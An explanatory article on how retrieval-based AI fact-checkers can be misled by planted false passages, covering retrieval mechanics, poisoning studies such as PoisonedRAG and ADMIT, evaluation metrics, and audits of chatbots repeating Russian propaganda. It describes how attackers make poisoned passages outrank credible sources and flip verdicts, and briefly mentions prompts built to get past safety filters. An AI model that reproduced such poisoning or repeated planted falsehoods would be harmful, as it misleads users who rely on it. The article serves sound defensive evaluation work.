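# Can retrieval-based AI fact-checkers withstand planted evidence when credible sources refute it?

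## How a retrieval-based fact-checker works and how its resistance is measured

Automated fact-checking is the use of software to judge claims against evidence. The task comes from journalism, where a professional can take several hours or days to check a single political claim by hand, according to *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021). Many current systems use a large language model to read the evidence. This is a program that has learned to interpret and write language from a very large body of text. On its own, the model can rely only on what it learned in training, which may be wrong or out of date. Developers therefore add a search step that fetches documents about the claim, and the model answers using both the documents and its training. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

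A retrieval-based fact-checker's verdict depends on what its search returns. Anyone can edit Wikipedia or publish a web page, so a person who wants a particular verdict can plant false passages where the fact-checker will look. Researchers have tested whether these systems still reach the right verdict when they can also retrieve credible sources on the same point. The numbers are easy to misread without knowing how the systems work and what each test counts.

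### From claim to verdict

As an invented example, suppose someone claims that the Harnwick town council banned leaf blowers in 2021, when in fact the council debated a ban and voted it down. The council's minutes record the vote and two local newspapers reported it, so there is good evidence that the claim is false.

The system first needs a search query, which can be the claim itself or a reworded version. In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, Ge, Wu and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 turn each claim into a yes-or-no question before sending it to Google, so the Harnwick claim would become "Did the Harnwick town council ban leaf blowers in 2021?" Searching fact-checkers, a more elaborate kind, split the claim into several questions and run a search for each. The system then searches the evidence pool, which is everything it could retrieve. The pool may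 be a fixed collection, such as a copy of Wikipedia, or the open web.

Next comes ranking. In the standard arrangement, which Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out formally, a small neural network called an encoder converts each text into a long list of numbers, its embedding. Texts about similar things get similar lists. The score of a passage T for a query Q is

S(Q, T) = Sim( f_Q(Q), f_T(T) )

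where f_Q and f_T are the encoders for queries and passages and Sim is a simple measure of closeness, such as the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The system keeps the k passages with the highest scores, and k is usually small: 5 or 10 in the tests discussed here. These k passages are the retrieved set. The model never sees the rest of the pool.

That formula does not take truth into account. A passage stating that Harnwick banned leaf blowers and one stating that it refused to will both score well. The minutes could score worse than either, because they may list the vote under "Item 14: noise". Conventional search engines have the same limitation. According to *Show Me the Work* (2025), a study of what professional fact-checkers need from automated tools, these tools typically rely on search engines optimised for relevance rather than for predicting veracity, which makes their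 retrieval worse.

The claim and the retrieved set then go to the verifier, the language model that reads the evidence and returns a verdict, usually "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) uses these labels for its collection of 185,445 claims, built for testing fact-checkers against Wikipedia. Its annotators had to judge whether the selected sentences alone gave strong reason to believe the claim or stronger reason to disbelieve it. Under their strict guidelines, a sentence describing Shakira as a Colombian singer did not refute "Shakira is Canadian", because a person can hold two citizenships.

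Those annotators labeled a claim "not enough information" when nothing in Wikipedia would settle it. A verifier in a running system uses the label when the k passages it receives don't settle the claim, even if others in the pool would. For example, if retrieval misses the Harnwick minutes and both newspaper reports, "not enough information" is the correct label for those passages, although the pool could have settled the claim.

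Guo and colleagues prefer the weaker labels "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" because fact-checking systems often do not assess the evidence itself. They point out that most approaches implicitly assume a trustworthy source, treat whatever comes out of it as evidence, and define veracity as agreement with that evidence. Planted evidence violates the assumption of a trustworthy source, yet by this definition a fact-checker that retrieves five false passages about Harnwick and returns "supported" has worked correctly.

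Finally, the system writes a justification, a short explanation of the verdict. It helps a reader see which passages the system considered, but a fluent justification can be convincing without accurately reflecting the reasoning that produced the verdict, a distinction that Guo and colleagues draw. Correct labels can also rest on the wrong passages. The baseline system that Thorne and colleagues built in 2018 labelled 50.91% of test claims correctly, but only 31.87% when they also required the correct evidence. That system is long obsolete, but it is still worth testing whether correct labels rest on the correct evidence.

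Searches can return conflicting evidence even without an attacker. Ge and colleagues checked a claim that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over remarks by President Macron. Google returned both a BBC report in which Pogba called the story "total fake" and a Mehr News Agency report that presented it as fact. Based on GPT-4's classification of the pages, 611 of the study's 3,180 claims had results both supporting and refuting them. A verifier therefore has to resolve disagreements between sources routinely, and a planted passage adds a deliberate one.

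### What a planted passage has to do

A planted passage is a false passage that someone has put into the evidence pool to change a verdict. Zou and colleagues derive two conditions it must meet to do harm. It must be among the k passages the system retrieves for the claim, and it must then lead the model to the answer the attacker wants. In the Harnwick case, a false passage must outrank other material about the council and then lead the verifier to answer "supported", even if the minutes are retrieved too.

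In their experiments, attacks that met only one of the two conditions almost always failed. The experiments tested question answering rather than fact-checking, using 100 factual questions from a set called Natural Questions, a pool of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages, five planted texts per question, and k = 5. PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, wrote the answers. Planted texts that met both conditions produced the attacker's answer for 97% of questions. Texts that were always retrieved but asserted no false answer did so for 3%, and texts written to influence the model but never retrieved did so for 2%. On two other question sets, no attack that failed one of the conditions succeeded on more than 6% of questions.

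A defender can therefore intervene at either retrieval or verification, and a good test result can also have two explanations. The fact-checker's verdict may hold because the verifier discounted the false passage, or because the retriever never passed it on. In the second case, the result doesn't show whether the verdict would hold if a false passage did reach the verifier.

The attack's 97% success rate came from a test with five planted texts and five retrieval slots. Planted text made up 96% of what the model read, so it had almost nothing credible to weigh against the falsehood. The result shows that the retrieval condition can be easy to meet and that a model shown almost only false text will usually repeat it. It doesn't show how the model would have behaved if it had also read refuting evidence. Zou and colleagues found that the attack succeeded less often when they raised k, the number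 of retrieved passages, above five and clean passages filled the extra slots.

Planted passages here make false claims and leave the verifier to reach its own verdict. Text that instructs the model to return a particular verdict is prompt injection. It is a separate problem with separate defences, and appears below only for comparison.

### Share of the pool and share of the retrieved set

A handful of false passages can matter even when credible sources dominate the collection, because the verifier reads only the passages retrieved for a claim. *ADMIT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the attack study closest to the question here, tested FEVER claims against a collection of 5,416,568 passages. Five planted passages would make up 0.92 per million of that collection. But if all five are retrieved, they make up half of what the verifier reads when it retrieves ten passages (k = 10) and all of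 it when it retrieves five (k = 5).

Two fractions are therefore needed. Pool share is planted passages as a fraction of the evidence pool; context share is planted passages as a fraction of the retrieved set. If m passages are planted for a claim and a proportion r of them reach the retrieved set, then

context share = r × m / k

and the size of the pool does not appear. (It can matter indirectly, since a bigger pool may hold more credible passages that compete for the k places.) One planted passage that is certain to reach a set of ten has a context share of 10%, whether the pool holds five thousand passages or five million.

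The four test collections used by Wu and colleagues differ greatly in size. SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, comes with only 5,183 passages, so five planted passages make up about one in a thousand, roughly a thousand times their share in FEVER. Yet the largest share of the context that planted passages can fill is the same in both. FEVER's poisoning rate is below one in a million in large part because Wikipedia is so big, so the low rate alone doesn't show that an attack is stealthy.

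The share of planted passages among those a fact-checker retrieves can't be worked out from their share of the evidence pool. *FACT2FICTION* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave each claim its own pool, averaging 823 clean items, and added about 1% planted passages, or some eight. Planted passages then made up 64.8% of everything retrieved by one fact-checker, DEFAME, and 25.4% of everything retrieved by another, InFact. The attack and the pool share were the same, but the two systems break up claims and form queries differently. Tests therefore need to record what the verifier was shown.

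Context share does not measure how much of the retrieved set is counter-evidence, meaning credible passages that contradict the verdict the attacker wants. Five false passages about Harnwick might be retrieved alongside five passages from the minutes and the two newspaper reports, or alongside five passages of advice on choosing a leaf blower. The context share is 50% in both cases, but only the first case tests whether refutation works.

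### What the tests count

The attack papers use overlapping names for their measures. The table gives the names used from here on.

| Measure | What it counts | Names in the papers |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal rate | Tested claims whose verdict flips between supported and refuted, as a share of all tested claims | Attack success rate |
| Failure rate | Tested claims that get any wrong verdict after planting, including "not enough information", as a share of all tested claims | System fail rate |
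| Retrieval recall | Planted passages that reach the retrieved set, as a share of those planted for the claim | Recall |
| Context share | Planted passages as a share of the retrieved set | Precision; successful injection rate |
| Pool share | Planted passages as a share of the evidence pool | Poisoning rate |

High recall here means that the search found most of the false documents, whereas in search engineering it means that the search found most of the useful ones. Wu and colleagues also report the deceived justification rate, which is the percentage of reversals in which the system writes a deceptive justification for its new verdict.

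Fact-checking tests calculate all of these rates over a selected group of claims. If a system already calls the Harnwick claim supported before anyone plants anything, an attacker who wants "supported" would score a success by doing nothing. Zou and colleagues could largely ignore this problem because each of their questions had a specific factual answer, and they picked an arbitrary wrong answer as the target, which the system was unlikely to give by accident. They could therefore count all 100 questions, even though the undisturbed system answered only 70% of the Natural Questions items correctly. In fact-checking, the two definite verdicts are opposites, so a mistaken verdict is very often already the one the attacker wants. The tests therefore run each claim against the clean pool first, keep the claims on which the system gives a definite verdict, then plant the passages and run those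 claims again.

The studies differ in which claims they test. Wu and colleagues took 100 claims from each dataset, 50 that their verifier had called supported and 50 that it had called refuted, and tried to make it reach the opposite verdict. Some of the original verdicts may have been wrong, so their reversal rate measures how easily a verdict changes and can count a correction as a successful attack. He and colleagues kept only claims that the system had correctly supported or refuted, so every reversal turns a correct verdict into a wrong one. This reduced the sample. Of 500 claims, 269 qualified for DEFAME, 274 for InFact, and 265 for a simple system that searches once, using the claim itself as the query.

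He and colleagues report a reversal rate of 42.4% for DEFAME with 1% planted evidence. That is about 114 of the 269 claims tested, or 23% of the original 500. The other 231 were excluded, either because DEFAME had not decided them correctly or because the right answer was neither "supported" nor "refuted". This selection matters when deciding whether to approve a system.

Keeping only the claims a system got right on its first run can also inflate the result a little. He and colleagues ran their language models at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves a good deal of chance in the output. A system may therefore get a claim wrong on the second run even without planted evidence, and because every selected claim started out right, these chance changes can only turn right answers into wrong ones. Repeating the run on the clean pool is an easy way to measure this effect. Wu and colleagues set their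 default verifier to a temperature of zero, which removes most of the effect.

Deciding how to score "not enough information" is harder, and the choice changes the results considerably. If the system refuted the Harnwick claim before planting and answers "not enough information" afterwards, the attacker did not get the endorsement, but the user has lost a correct refutation. The failure rate counts this case and the reversal rate does not. At the 1% level again, DEFAME has a reversal rate of 42.4% and a failure rate of 55.8%, while InFact has rates of 46.0% and 65.3%. Wu and colleagues found a smaller gap on FEVER claims, where counting "not enough information" added between 4 and 10 points, depending on the number of planted passages. One reason may be that He and colleagues used AVeriTeC, a dataset of claims from professional fact-checking organisations, which has a fourth label for conflicting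 evidence. That label gives a system one more way to be wrong without reversing its verdict.

Which rate matters depends on what happens to an undecided claim. If it goes to a human checker, a "not enough information" verdict takes up some of the checker's time, and the reversal rate is the better guide to danger. If the product publishes its verdicts unreviewed, or a platform leaves a post alone unless the system refutes it, an attacker can succeed just by preventing a clear verdict, and the failure rate is the better guide. But the failure rate doesn't distinguish a verifier that withholds a verdict because it detects suspicious evidence from one that can no longer assess the claim, so a test report needs both rates.

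### What a hundred claims can settle

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as the verifier, with one planted passage among ten, and counted 44 reversals in 100 FEVER claims. A different hundred claims from the same dataset would have given a somewhat different count. The standard error of a proportion p from n claims is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.44 × 0.56 / 100), or just under 5 percentage points. A margin of 1.96 standard errors on either side gives a 95% interval from about 34% to 54%. The Wilson interval, which is more reliable for small samples, runs from 35% to 54%. The verifier's true reversal rate on such claims could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about a third to just over half.

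A sample of 100 claims is enough to show that the problem is large, but too small for finer comparisons such as ranking models. In the same setting o1-mini, an OpenAI model built for step-by-step reasoning, reversed on 50 claims in 100. Two independent samples of this size can differ by almost 14 points through chance alone, so the six-point gap is very weak evidence about which model is more resistant. Small changes within one model's results call for the same caution. As the number of planted passages rose from one to five, GPT-4o reversed on 44, 53, 59, 57 and 63 claims. Wu and colleagues attribute such unevenness to the verdicts of "not enough information" that their reversal rate leaves out. That may be part of it, but a dip of two claims in a hundred could easily be chance.

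Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many claims. The 269 claims in the DEFAME test narrow it to roughly 37% to 48%. Small samples also make it hard to show that a defence works. A system with a true reversal rate of 3% would still show zero reversals in about one of every twenty tests of 100 claims. At a 3% reversal rate, a service that checks ten thousand targeted claims would have about three hundred verdicts reversed.

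These intervals also cover only sampling error among claims of the same kind, facing the same attack. FEVER's annotators made their claims, which average about nine words, by extracting and altering facts from popular Wikipedia pages. A rumour from last week, on which the pool may hold two credible passages or none, belongs to a different population, so testing more FEVER claims will not reduce the uncertainty about it.

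## Getting refuting evidence into the pool and in front of the model

FEVER's false claims are altered Wikipedia facts, so Wikipedia already has a page that contradicts each one. But rumours start when people invent or misread things that nobody had reason to deny in advance, so a system that searches for a denial may find nothing, or only the rumour.

### False claims that nobody has refuted yet

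Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, argue that this is the usual situation with harmful misinformation. Their main example is a claim that making COVID-19 vaccines could kill half a million sharks. Credible outlets would probably have reported this if it were true, but because it was false, nobody had written an article saying that vaccine production doesn't kill sharks. Human fact-checkers refuted the claim by tracing it to a false assumption, that the vaccines used squalene, a substance harvested from sharks. Information about vaccine ingredients counts against the claim only once somebody knows that the claim depends on this assumption.

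Glockner and colleagues therefore separate two kinds of refutation. Global counter-evidence rules out a claim regardless of where the claim came from. The Harnwick minutes do this because they show that the council voted down a leaf-blower ban in 2021 rather than passing one. Other evidence refutes a claim only with what they call a source guarantee, an assurance that the evidence is, or refers to, what the claimant relied on. Suppose a post says that Harnwick council is secretly planning a ban for next year, and no minutes contradict it. A human checker might settle the matter by tracing the story to a joke column in a local newsletter. But the column makes the same claim word for word, so a retriever that found it would give the verifier a passage that supports the claim.

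To see how often each kind matters, Glockner and colleagues read the fact-checking articles for 100 false claims from PolitiFact and Snopes, two American fact-checking organisations. They set aside 25 claims that text-based systems could not handle, such as those involving manipulated images. Of the other 75, the human checkers refuted 20 (26.7%) with global counter-evidence. For 49 (65.3%) they relied on the claim's source, usually showing that it didn't say what the claimant thought, and otherwise that it was satire or not credible. For five they pointed out that no trusted evidence supported the claim, and for one they relied on expert statements.

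The 26.7% figure is based on 75 claims, so its 95% confidence interval is about 18% to 38%. Sorting claims by strategy also takes some judgement. PolitiFact and Snopes mostly cover English-speaking countries with plenty of official records, and direct refutations are probably rarer where there are fewer records.

Searching harder for the text of the claim doesn't solve this problem. One of the false claims said that a protest in Holland was against COVID-19 measures, when the protesters actually opposed gas extraction. An accurate report of the gas protest refutes the claim only if both are about the same event, but they disagree on the protest's cause, which is the detail that would link them. A system has to suspect that the claim is false before it can match them. Glockner and colleagues think the solution is context, such as who posted the claim and where. Human checkers have this context,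 but most automated systems never receive it.

Benchmarks can hide a lack of refuting evidence, because the evidence they collect can include fact-checkers' published verdicts. MultiFC, a large set of real claims, uses evidence found through Google. Glockner and colleagues ran an automatic search for leaked evidence, meaning evidence that came from a fact-checking article or discussed the claim's truth. The search flagged leaks for 69.7% of MultiFC's 16,244 false claims. They then read the evidence for 100 of the remaining claims. Of these, 32 also had leaked evidence, and only 15 had any refuting evidence from before the fact-check. Forty had evidence supporting the claim, and for 35 of those the evidence was itself misinformation.

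They also trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict verdicts from this material. On PolitiFact claims it was right about 59% of the time where it had leaked evidence and 26% where it had none. A current model would score differently, but the task is also easy for it when a passage begins by calling the story a hoax. Using published fact-checks is sensible for rumours that recur, but a score earned with those fact-checks doesn't carry over to a claim that nobody has checked.

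### When retrieved passages make a good verifier worse

Refuting evidence can also exist without reaching the verifier. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) measured how much this hurts verification by keeping the verifier fixed and changing only its evidence, none of which was planted. The verifier, Anthropic's 2026 model Claude Opus 4.8, judged 63 claims from AVeriTeC, a set of professionally checked claims, and 55 from ClimateCheck, which pairs social-media posts about the climate with scientific abstracts.

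| Evidence given to Claude Opus 4.8 | Accuracy, AVeriTeC | Accuracy, ClimateCheck |
|---|---|---|
| None, only the claim | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| Passages from a word-matching retriever | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Passages after an optional second search | 47.6% | 56.4% |
| Reference evidence chosen by annotators | 87.3% | 70.9% |

On AVeriTeC, ordinary retrieval made the model far less accurate than no retrieval. With ordinary retrieval, it got 24 of 63 verdicts right (38.1%, with a 95% interval of roughly 27% to 50%). When it saw only the claim, the interval was 70% to 89%, so the difference is clear even in this small sample. The sample can't show that reference evidence beats no evidence, because that gap is only four claims. Usmanova and colleagues treat gaps under about five points as possible label noise, because they found that many apparent errors in these datasets were questionable labels or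 borderline cases.

The retriever used TF-IDF, a decades-old method that ranks documents by the words they share with the claim, giving rare words more weight. Across AVeriTeC it recovered only about 13% of the reference evidence. A better search engine would presumably have done less damage, although the winner and runner-up of a 2025 AVeriTeC contest recovered even less in their first five passages by the same measure. The measure is strict because it compares retrieved web text with questions and answers written by annotators, so a page that states the right fact in different words can count as a miss.

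Meta's older Llama 3.1 70B, tested in the same study with a similar word-matching retriever, improved on AVeriTeC from 64.0% to 70.8% when it got retrieved passages. Opus lost 43 points, which is odd because it is a much stronger model. One possible explanation is that Opus followed its instructions more literally. The prompts for the Llama models said to answer "not enough evidence" when the evidence was insufficient, and if the Opus prompt did the same, many of its 39 errors may have been accurate descriptions of useless passages. Usmanova and colleagues do not break down Opus's answers by label, so poor retrieval could have either misled the model or made it abstain. The difference matters to builders because users would see a false verdict only if the model was misled.

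The 81.0% may reflect memory, since AVeriTeC appeared in 2023 and its claims and the fact-checkers' verdicts had been online for years when Anthropic trained Opus 4.8. Guessing "refuted" would also help, because nearly 60% of AVeriTeC's training claims carry that label. Neither memory nor guessing helps much with a claim that first appeared yesterday, so retrieval could easily do better than no retrieval on such a claim.

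Zeng, Gupta and colleagues saw a similar loss with misleading material that people had written for their own reasons. In *Worse than Zero-shot?* (2025), they collected Reddit discussions related to 2,648 political claims from PolitiFact. Only 36.1% of the claims had a document that helped a model reach the right verdict, and 29.8% had at least one that misled it. Every retrieval system they tested did worse with these documents than without them. They deliberately chose a difficult source and labelled documents by their effect on a language model's answer, so some of the measured harm results from the labelling method. The shortage of helpful documents is harder to attribute to these choices.

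### What fills the retrieved set as the web changes

The pool also changes while a system is in use. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, simulated the spread of AI-written pages. They collected ten Google results for each of 1,000 search questions with known answers. Then they added AI-written pages one at a time, up to twenty per question, which brought the AI-written share of the pool to 67%. At each step they counted how many of the top ten results were AI-written.

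Yu and colleagues tested two scenarios. In one, a model compiled new articles from the existing Google results, as a content farm might. A second model judged 67% of these articles correct, compared with 52% of the Google pages. In the other scenario, the added pages contained false details, and the second model judged 38% of them correct. Yu and colleagues ranked the results with BM25, a standard word-matching formula, and separately with a small language model.

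| Pages added | Ranker | Share of top ten when AI-written pages are 33% of pool | At 50% | At 67% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled from existing results | BM25 | 43% | 68% | 81% |
| Compiled from existing results | Language model | 45% | 76% | 80% |
| With false details | BM25 | 14% | 24% | 19% |
| With false details | Language model | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The compiled articles took a disproportionate share of the top ten results, but accuracy barely changed, falling from 68.2% to 67.7% under BM25 and rising slightly under the language-model ranker. The concern for fact-checking is that they displaced original pages, which made up only about two of the ten results by the last step. If the Harnwick minutes were among the original pages, they would probably have dropped out. The compiled articles might still report the vote correctly, but several could be repeating one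 newspaper story. A verifier reading ten passages would have no obvious way to know that, and an accuracy score wouldn't reveal the loss of original pages.

Under BM25, 19% to 24% of the retrieved pages contained false details. Random selection would have produced 67% by the end, so BM25 favoured the original pages. Yu and colleagues call the BM25 result a critical vulnerability, but the answering model hardly ever cited the false pages, and accuracy fell by only about two and a half points. These results are mildly encouraging about careless falsehood but are weaker evidence about an attack, because the simulated pages came from generic prompts and not from someone studying how a particular system searches. When He and colleagues aimed their planted passages at particular fact-checkers, 1% of the pool was enough to supply most of what DEFAME retrieved. The near-zero figures for the language-model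 ranker have the same limitation, and the same model, GPT-5-nano, both wrote and ranked the pages.

### False content published for chatbots to find

Chatbots with web search do roughly what a retrieval-based fact-checker does, and people have been publishing false material for them to find. Most published figures on this come from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims. In June 2024 it tested ten chatbots on 19 invented stories from a network of sites posing as American local newspapers. Futurism reported in *Top Chatbots are Parroting Russian Propaganda, Report Finds* that about a third of the 570 answers repeated the stories, often citing the fake newspapers as sources.

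NewsGuard's best-known audit, from March 2025, concerned the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites unrelated to the Russian newspaper of that name. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, count 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024 and say that it aims to influence AI models rather than human readers. Their evidence for that aim is indirect. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The sites also have hardly any human visitors, according to the Dutch technology site Tweakers, in *'Russisch netwerk kan AI-chatbots beïnvloeden met nepnieuws'*. Tweakers also reports that NewsGuard put 15 false stories to ten chatbots in several phrasings. Of the 450 answers,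 about 34% repeated the falsehood, 48% debunked it and 18% gave no information.

A broader NewsGuard comparison later in 2025 found that chatbots repeated false claims about the news in 35% of answers, up from 18% a year before. Sadeghi's explanation, reported by the Ukrainian outlet Mezha in *ChatGPT, Meta AI та інші чат-боти брешуть вдвічі частіше*, is that chatbots had stopped declining such questions and begun answering them from live search results. If that is right, much of the rise came from answers to questions that chatbots would previously have declined. The 35% is also an average across products whose rates ranged from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's Pi.

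The latest figures are more encouraging. In August 2026 the American broadcaster NPR published a test designed with NewsGuard, using 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had in fact shelled. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that every chatbot challenged the premise of that question, and that across all 30 questions the chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time. According to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, the test compared six chatbots with four search engines. The chatbots were better than traditional search links at challenging the falsehoods. The AI summaries above search results did worse, but still challenged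 the falsehoods most of the time.

The figures of 48% in 2025 and about 75% in 2026 can't be read as a trend, because the questions, phrasings and scoring all differ. NPR also judged the answers against fact-checks that NewsGuard had already written, so refutations of these stories already existed. A month earlier, Euronews reported in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) that chatbots were still citing Russian propaganda.

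### Planting or a lack of other sources

Researchers disagree about whether the Pravda results show successful planting. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) attribute the results mainly to data voids, topics that reliable sources hardly cover, so that a search returns whatever else is there. In April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, with repeated runs in Manchester and Bern. Of 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four of those 34 used the Pravda link to support the false claim.

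The three questions about well-known claims that the press had widely debunked, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, produced no Pravda citations. All 34 came from the ten narrower questions, five adapted from NewsGuard's audit and five written to match details found only in Pravda stories. Alyukov and colleagues reason that if flooding the web had worked, Pravda links would have turned up across all kinds of questions.

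They also criticise the NewsGuard audit for withholding its full set of prompts and its scoring rules, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers as repetitions although the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation. NewsGuard's breakdown does have a separate category for debunking, so the last complaint must be about how it sorted individual answers, which outsiders can't check without the scoring rules. Their own study, which they call preliminary, has 416 answers but covers only 13 topics, because it asked the same 13 questions many times.

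The two explanations are less opposed than the dispute suggests. A planted page has the best chance of being retrieved where few other pages compete with it, so successful planting would also show up mainly on obscure questions. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target such gaps, but they doubt that Pravda does, because it republishes pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media cover the subject. That is a reasonable point about Pravda's intentions, but intentions matter less to someone running a fact-checker. The verifier should answer "not enough information" when a search on an obscure claim finds nothing, but if the search finds only five Pravda pages, they give it a reason to answer "supported".

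The audits agree that the danger is greatest on thinly covered topics. Adding reliable sources on those topics helps under either explanation, as does checking how the system treats a doubtful source once it has found one. About a third of the answers that cited Pravda without endorsing it presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives a false story more credibility than it deserves. Rating the sources themselves is a separate defence.

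### Checks on the evidence supply

A builder can measure much of this before anyone simulates an attack, starting with how often refuting evidence exists. The builder can sample false claims like those the service will receive, including recent ones, and have people search the pool for evidence that predates any fact-check. For each claim, they can record whether the evidence contradicts it directly or only helps someone who knows where the claim came from. Claims that already have a published fact-check are best counted separately, because they make the pool look better stocked than it is. If the system still refutes claims for which the pool has no usable evidence, it is probably relying on what its model learned in training.

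Next comes how often that evidence reaches the verifier. For every claim with a direct refutation in the pool, count the refuting passages among the k that the system retrieves. People should read the retrieved passages for this, since a list of reference documents will miss others that refute the claim equally well. If direct refutations exist for a share e of false claims, and the system retrieves at least one for a share h of those, then the verifier sees a refutation for

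e × h

of all false claims. With invented figures of 60% and 50%, that comes to 30%. Replacing the verifier would do little for the other 70%. A low e calls for more sources or for human checkers who can trace a claim's origin, while a low h calls for better queries, a better retriever or a larger k. Usmanova and colleagues recommend testing retrieval and verdicts separately for this reason. Repeating the count every few months would show whether new pages are pushing the refutations out.

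The last check is whether the verdict depends on the refuting passages. For claims that the system refutes, the evaluator removes those passages and replaces them with neutral ones on the same topic, so that k stays the same. A verifier that relied on the evidence should now answer "not enough information". If it still answers "refuted", it is using what it learned in training or some cue in the claim's wording. That may be harmless in itself, but the claim can't be used later to show that credible passages outweighed planted ones. If the answer becomes "supported", either something left in the retrieved set is already misleading or the verifier treats a lack of refutation as support.

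The verifier should also check each claim once with no passages, once with reference evidence, as in the Opus test, and once more with the retrieved set unchanged. This last run shows how much verdicts vary by chance. Wherever possible, the claims should be newer than the verifier's training data. On a set like AVeriTeC, where Opus 4.8 got 81% right without any evidence, removing the refutations might change very little.

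## Testing the verdict when false and credible passages appear together

Suppose retrieval works, and the verifier receives the Harnwick minutes and both newspaper reports along with one false passage. It must then choose between the credible sources and the false one. For a while, one could reasonably expect it to choose correctly, because the best-known demonstrations of planted evidence gave the model almost nothing else to read.

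### What the earlier tests left open

The 97% success rate that Zou and colleagues reported for PaLM 2 was typical of their results. Across eight language models and three question sets, the same attack produced the attacker's answer for 88% to 99% of questions. But planted text made up 89% to 100% of the retrieved passages, depending on the question set. Wu and colleagues describe such attacks as easily mitigated when the system also retrieves clean evidence, which was a reasonable expectation.

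Results from a comparison attack in the same study by Zou and colleagues suggest otherwise. Its false passages were harder to retrieve, so on average they filled only 48% of the retrieved set for Natural Questions and 36% for MS-MARCO, a question set with a pool of web pages. The system still gave the attacker's answer to 69% and 57% of questions, respectively. But if those averages combine questions where false passages filled the whole set with questions where they filled none of it, the result doesn't show how the system handles mixed evidence.

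Du, Bosselut and Manning had already tested mixed evidence in their 2022 paper, *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems*. They used Grover, a language model trained on news articles, to write false articles about FEVER claims, and added the articles to the Wikipedia pool. Three verification systems, all much smaller than today's language models, then judged claims whose correct label was "refuted" or "not enough information". The table gives the percentage they labelled correctly.

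| System | Correct label | Original evidence | At most one planted sentence retrieved | No limit on planted sentences | Planted evidence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorefBERT | Refuted | 74.0 | 47.2 | 39.6 | 27.1 |
| CorefBERT | Not enough information | 72.1 | 22.4 | 17.5 | 15.3 |
| KGAT | Refuted | 72.5 | 48.6 | 42.5 | 31.5 |
| KGAT | Not enough information | 69.0 | 19.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| MLA | Refuted | 78.7 | 73.0 | 71.8 | 29.8 |
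| MLA | Not enough information | 73.1 | 48.8 | 31.9 | 28.3 |

A single planted sentence reduced the accuracy of CorefBERT and KGAT on refuted claims by about a third. MLA's accuracy fell by less than six points, and barely further without the one-sentence limit. It collapsed only when all the evidence was planted, so MLA's resistance depended on having credible sentences. MLA also had a stricter sentence retriever, trained to reject irrelevant sentences from the right article, which may have let fewer false sentences through. The accuracy figures don't show whether the retriever or the verifier made MLA more resistant.

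All three systems did far worse on claims that the original evidence didn't settle. Du and colleagues connect this with data voids, since nothing retrieved contradicts the planted sentence. They also checked that the harm came from what the planted sentences said, not the loss of the sentences they displaced. Random Wikipedia sentences in the same places lowered accuracy by about 7%, compared with about 30% for the planted ones.

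Du and colleagues' comparison with text written by people is less convincing. They added 74 million documents from news articles that shared keywords with the claims, and accuracy fell by only about three points. They treat this as a comparison with existing online misinformation, but most of those articles were presumably accurate.

### One false passage among ten

The systems that Du and colleagues tested can't weigh competing accounts as a modern language model can, so newer verifiers might have coped better. Wu and colleagues built ADMIT to find out. They added two datasets to FEVER and SciFact: HealthVer, a set of health claims, and Climate-FEVER, a set of climate claims. The verifier read five or ten passages for each of the 100 claims per dataset, and one to five planted passages could take some of those places. Wu and colleagues had no access to the target verifier when they prepared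 the planted passages, so they tested the passages against a stand-in. They used eleven language models as verifiers, which gave 440 combinations of dataset, model, number of passages retrieved and number planted.

When the system retrieved ten passages, it found at least 99% of the planted ones, so one planted passage made up about 10% of the context and five made up about 50%. The table gives reversal rates for GPT-4o, o1-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta.

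| Verifier | Context share | FEVER | HealthVer | SciFact | Climate-FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10% | 44% | 21% | 48% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 59% | 54% | 72% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 63% | 59% | 82% | 67% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 58% | 43% | 54% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30% | 68% | 66% | 79% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 73% | 76% | 85% | 76% |
| o1-mini | 10% | 50% | 40% | 46% | 55% |
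| o1-mini | 30% | 68% | 55% | 61% | 63% |
| o1-mini | 50% | 59% | 64% | 66% | 61% |

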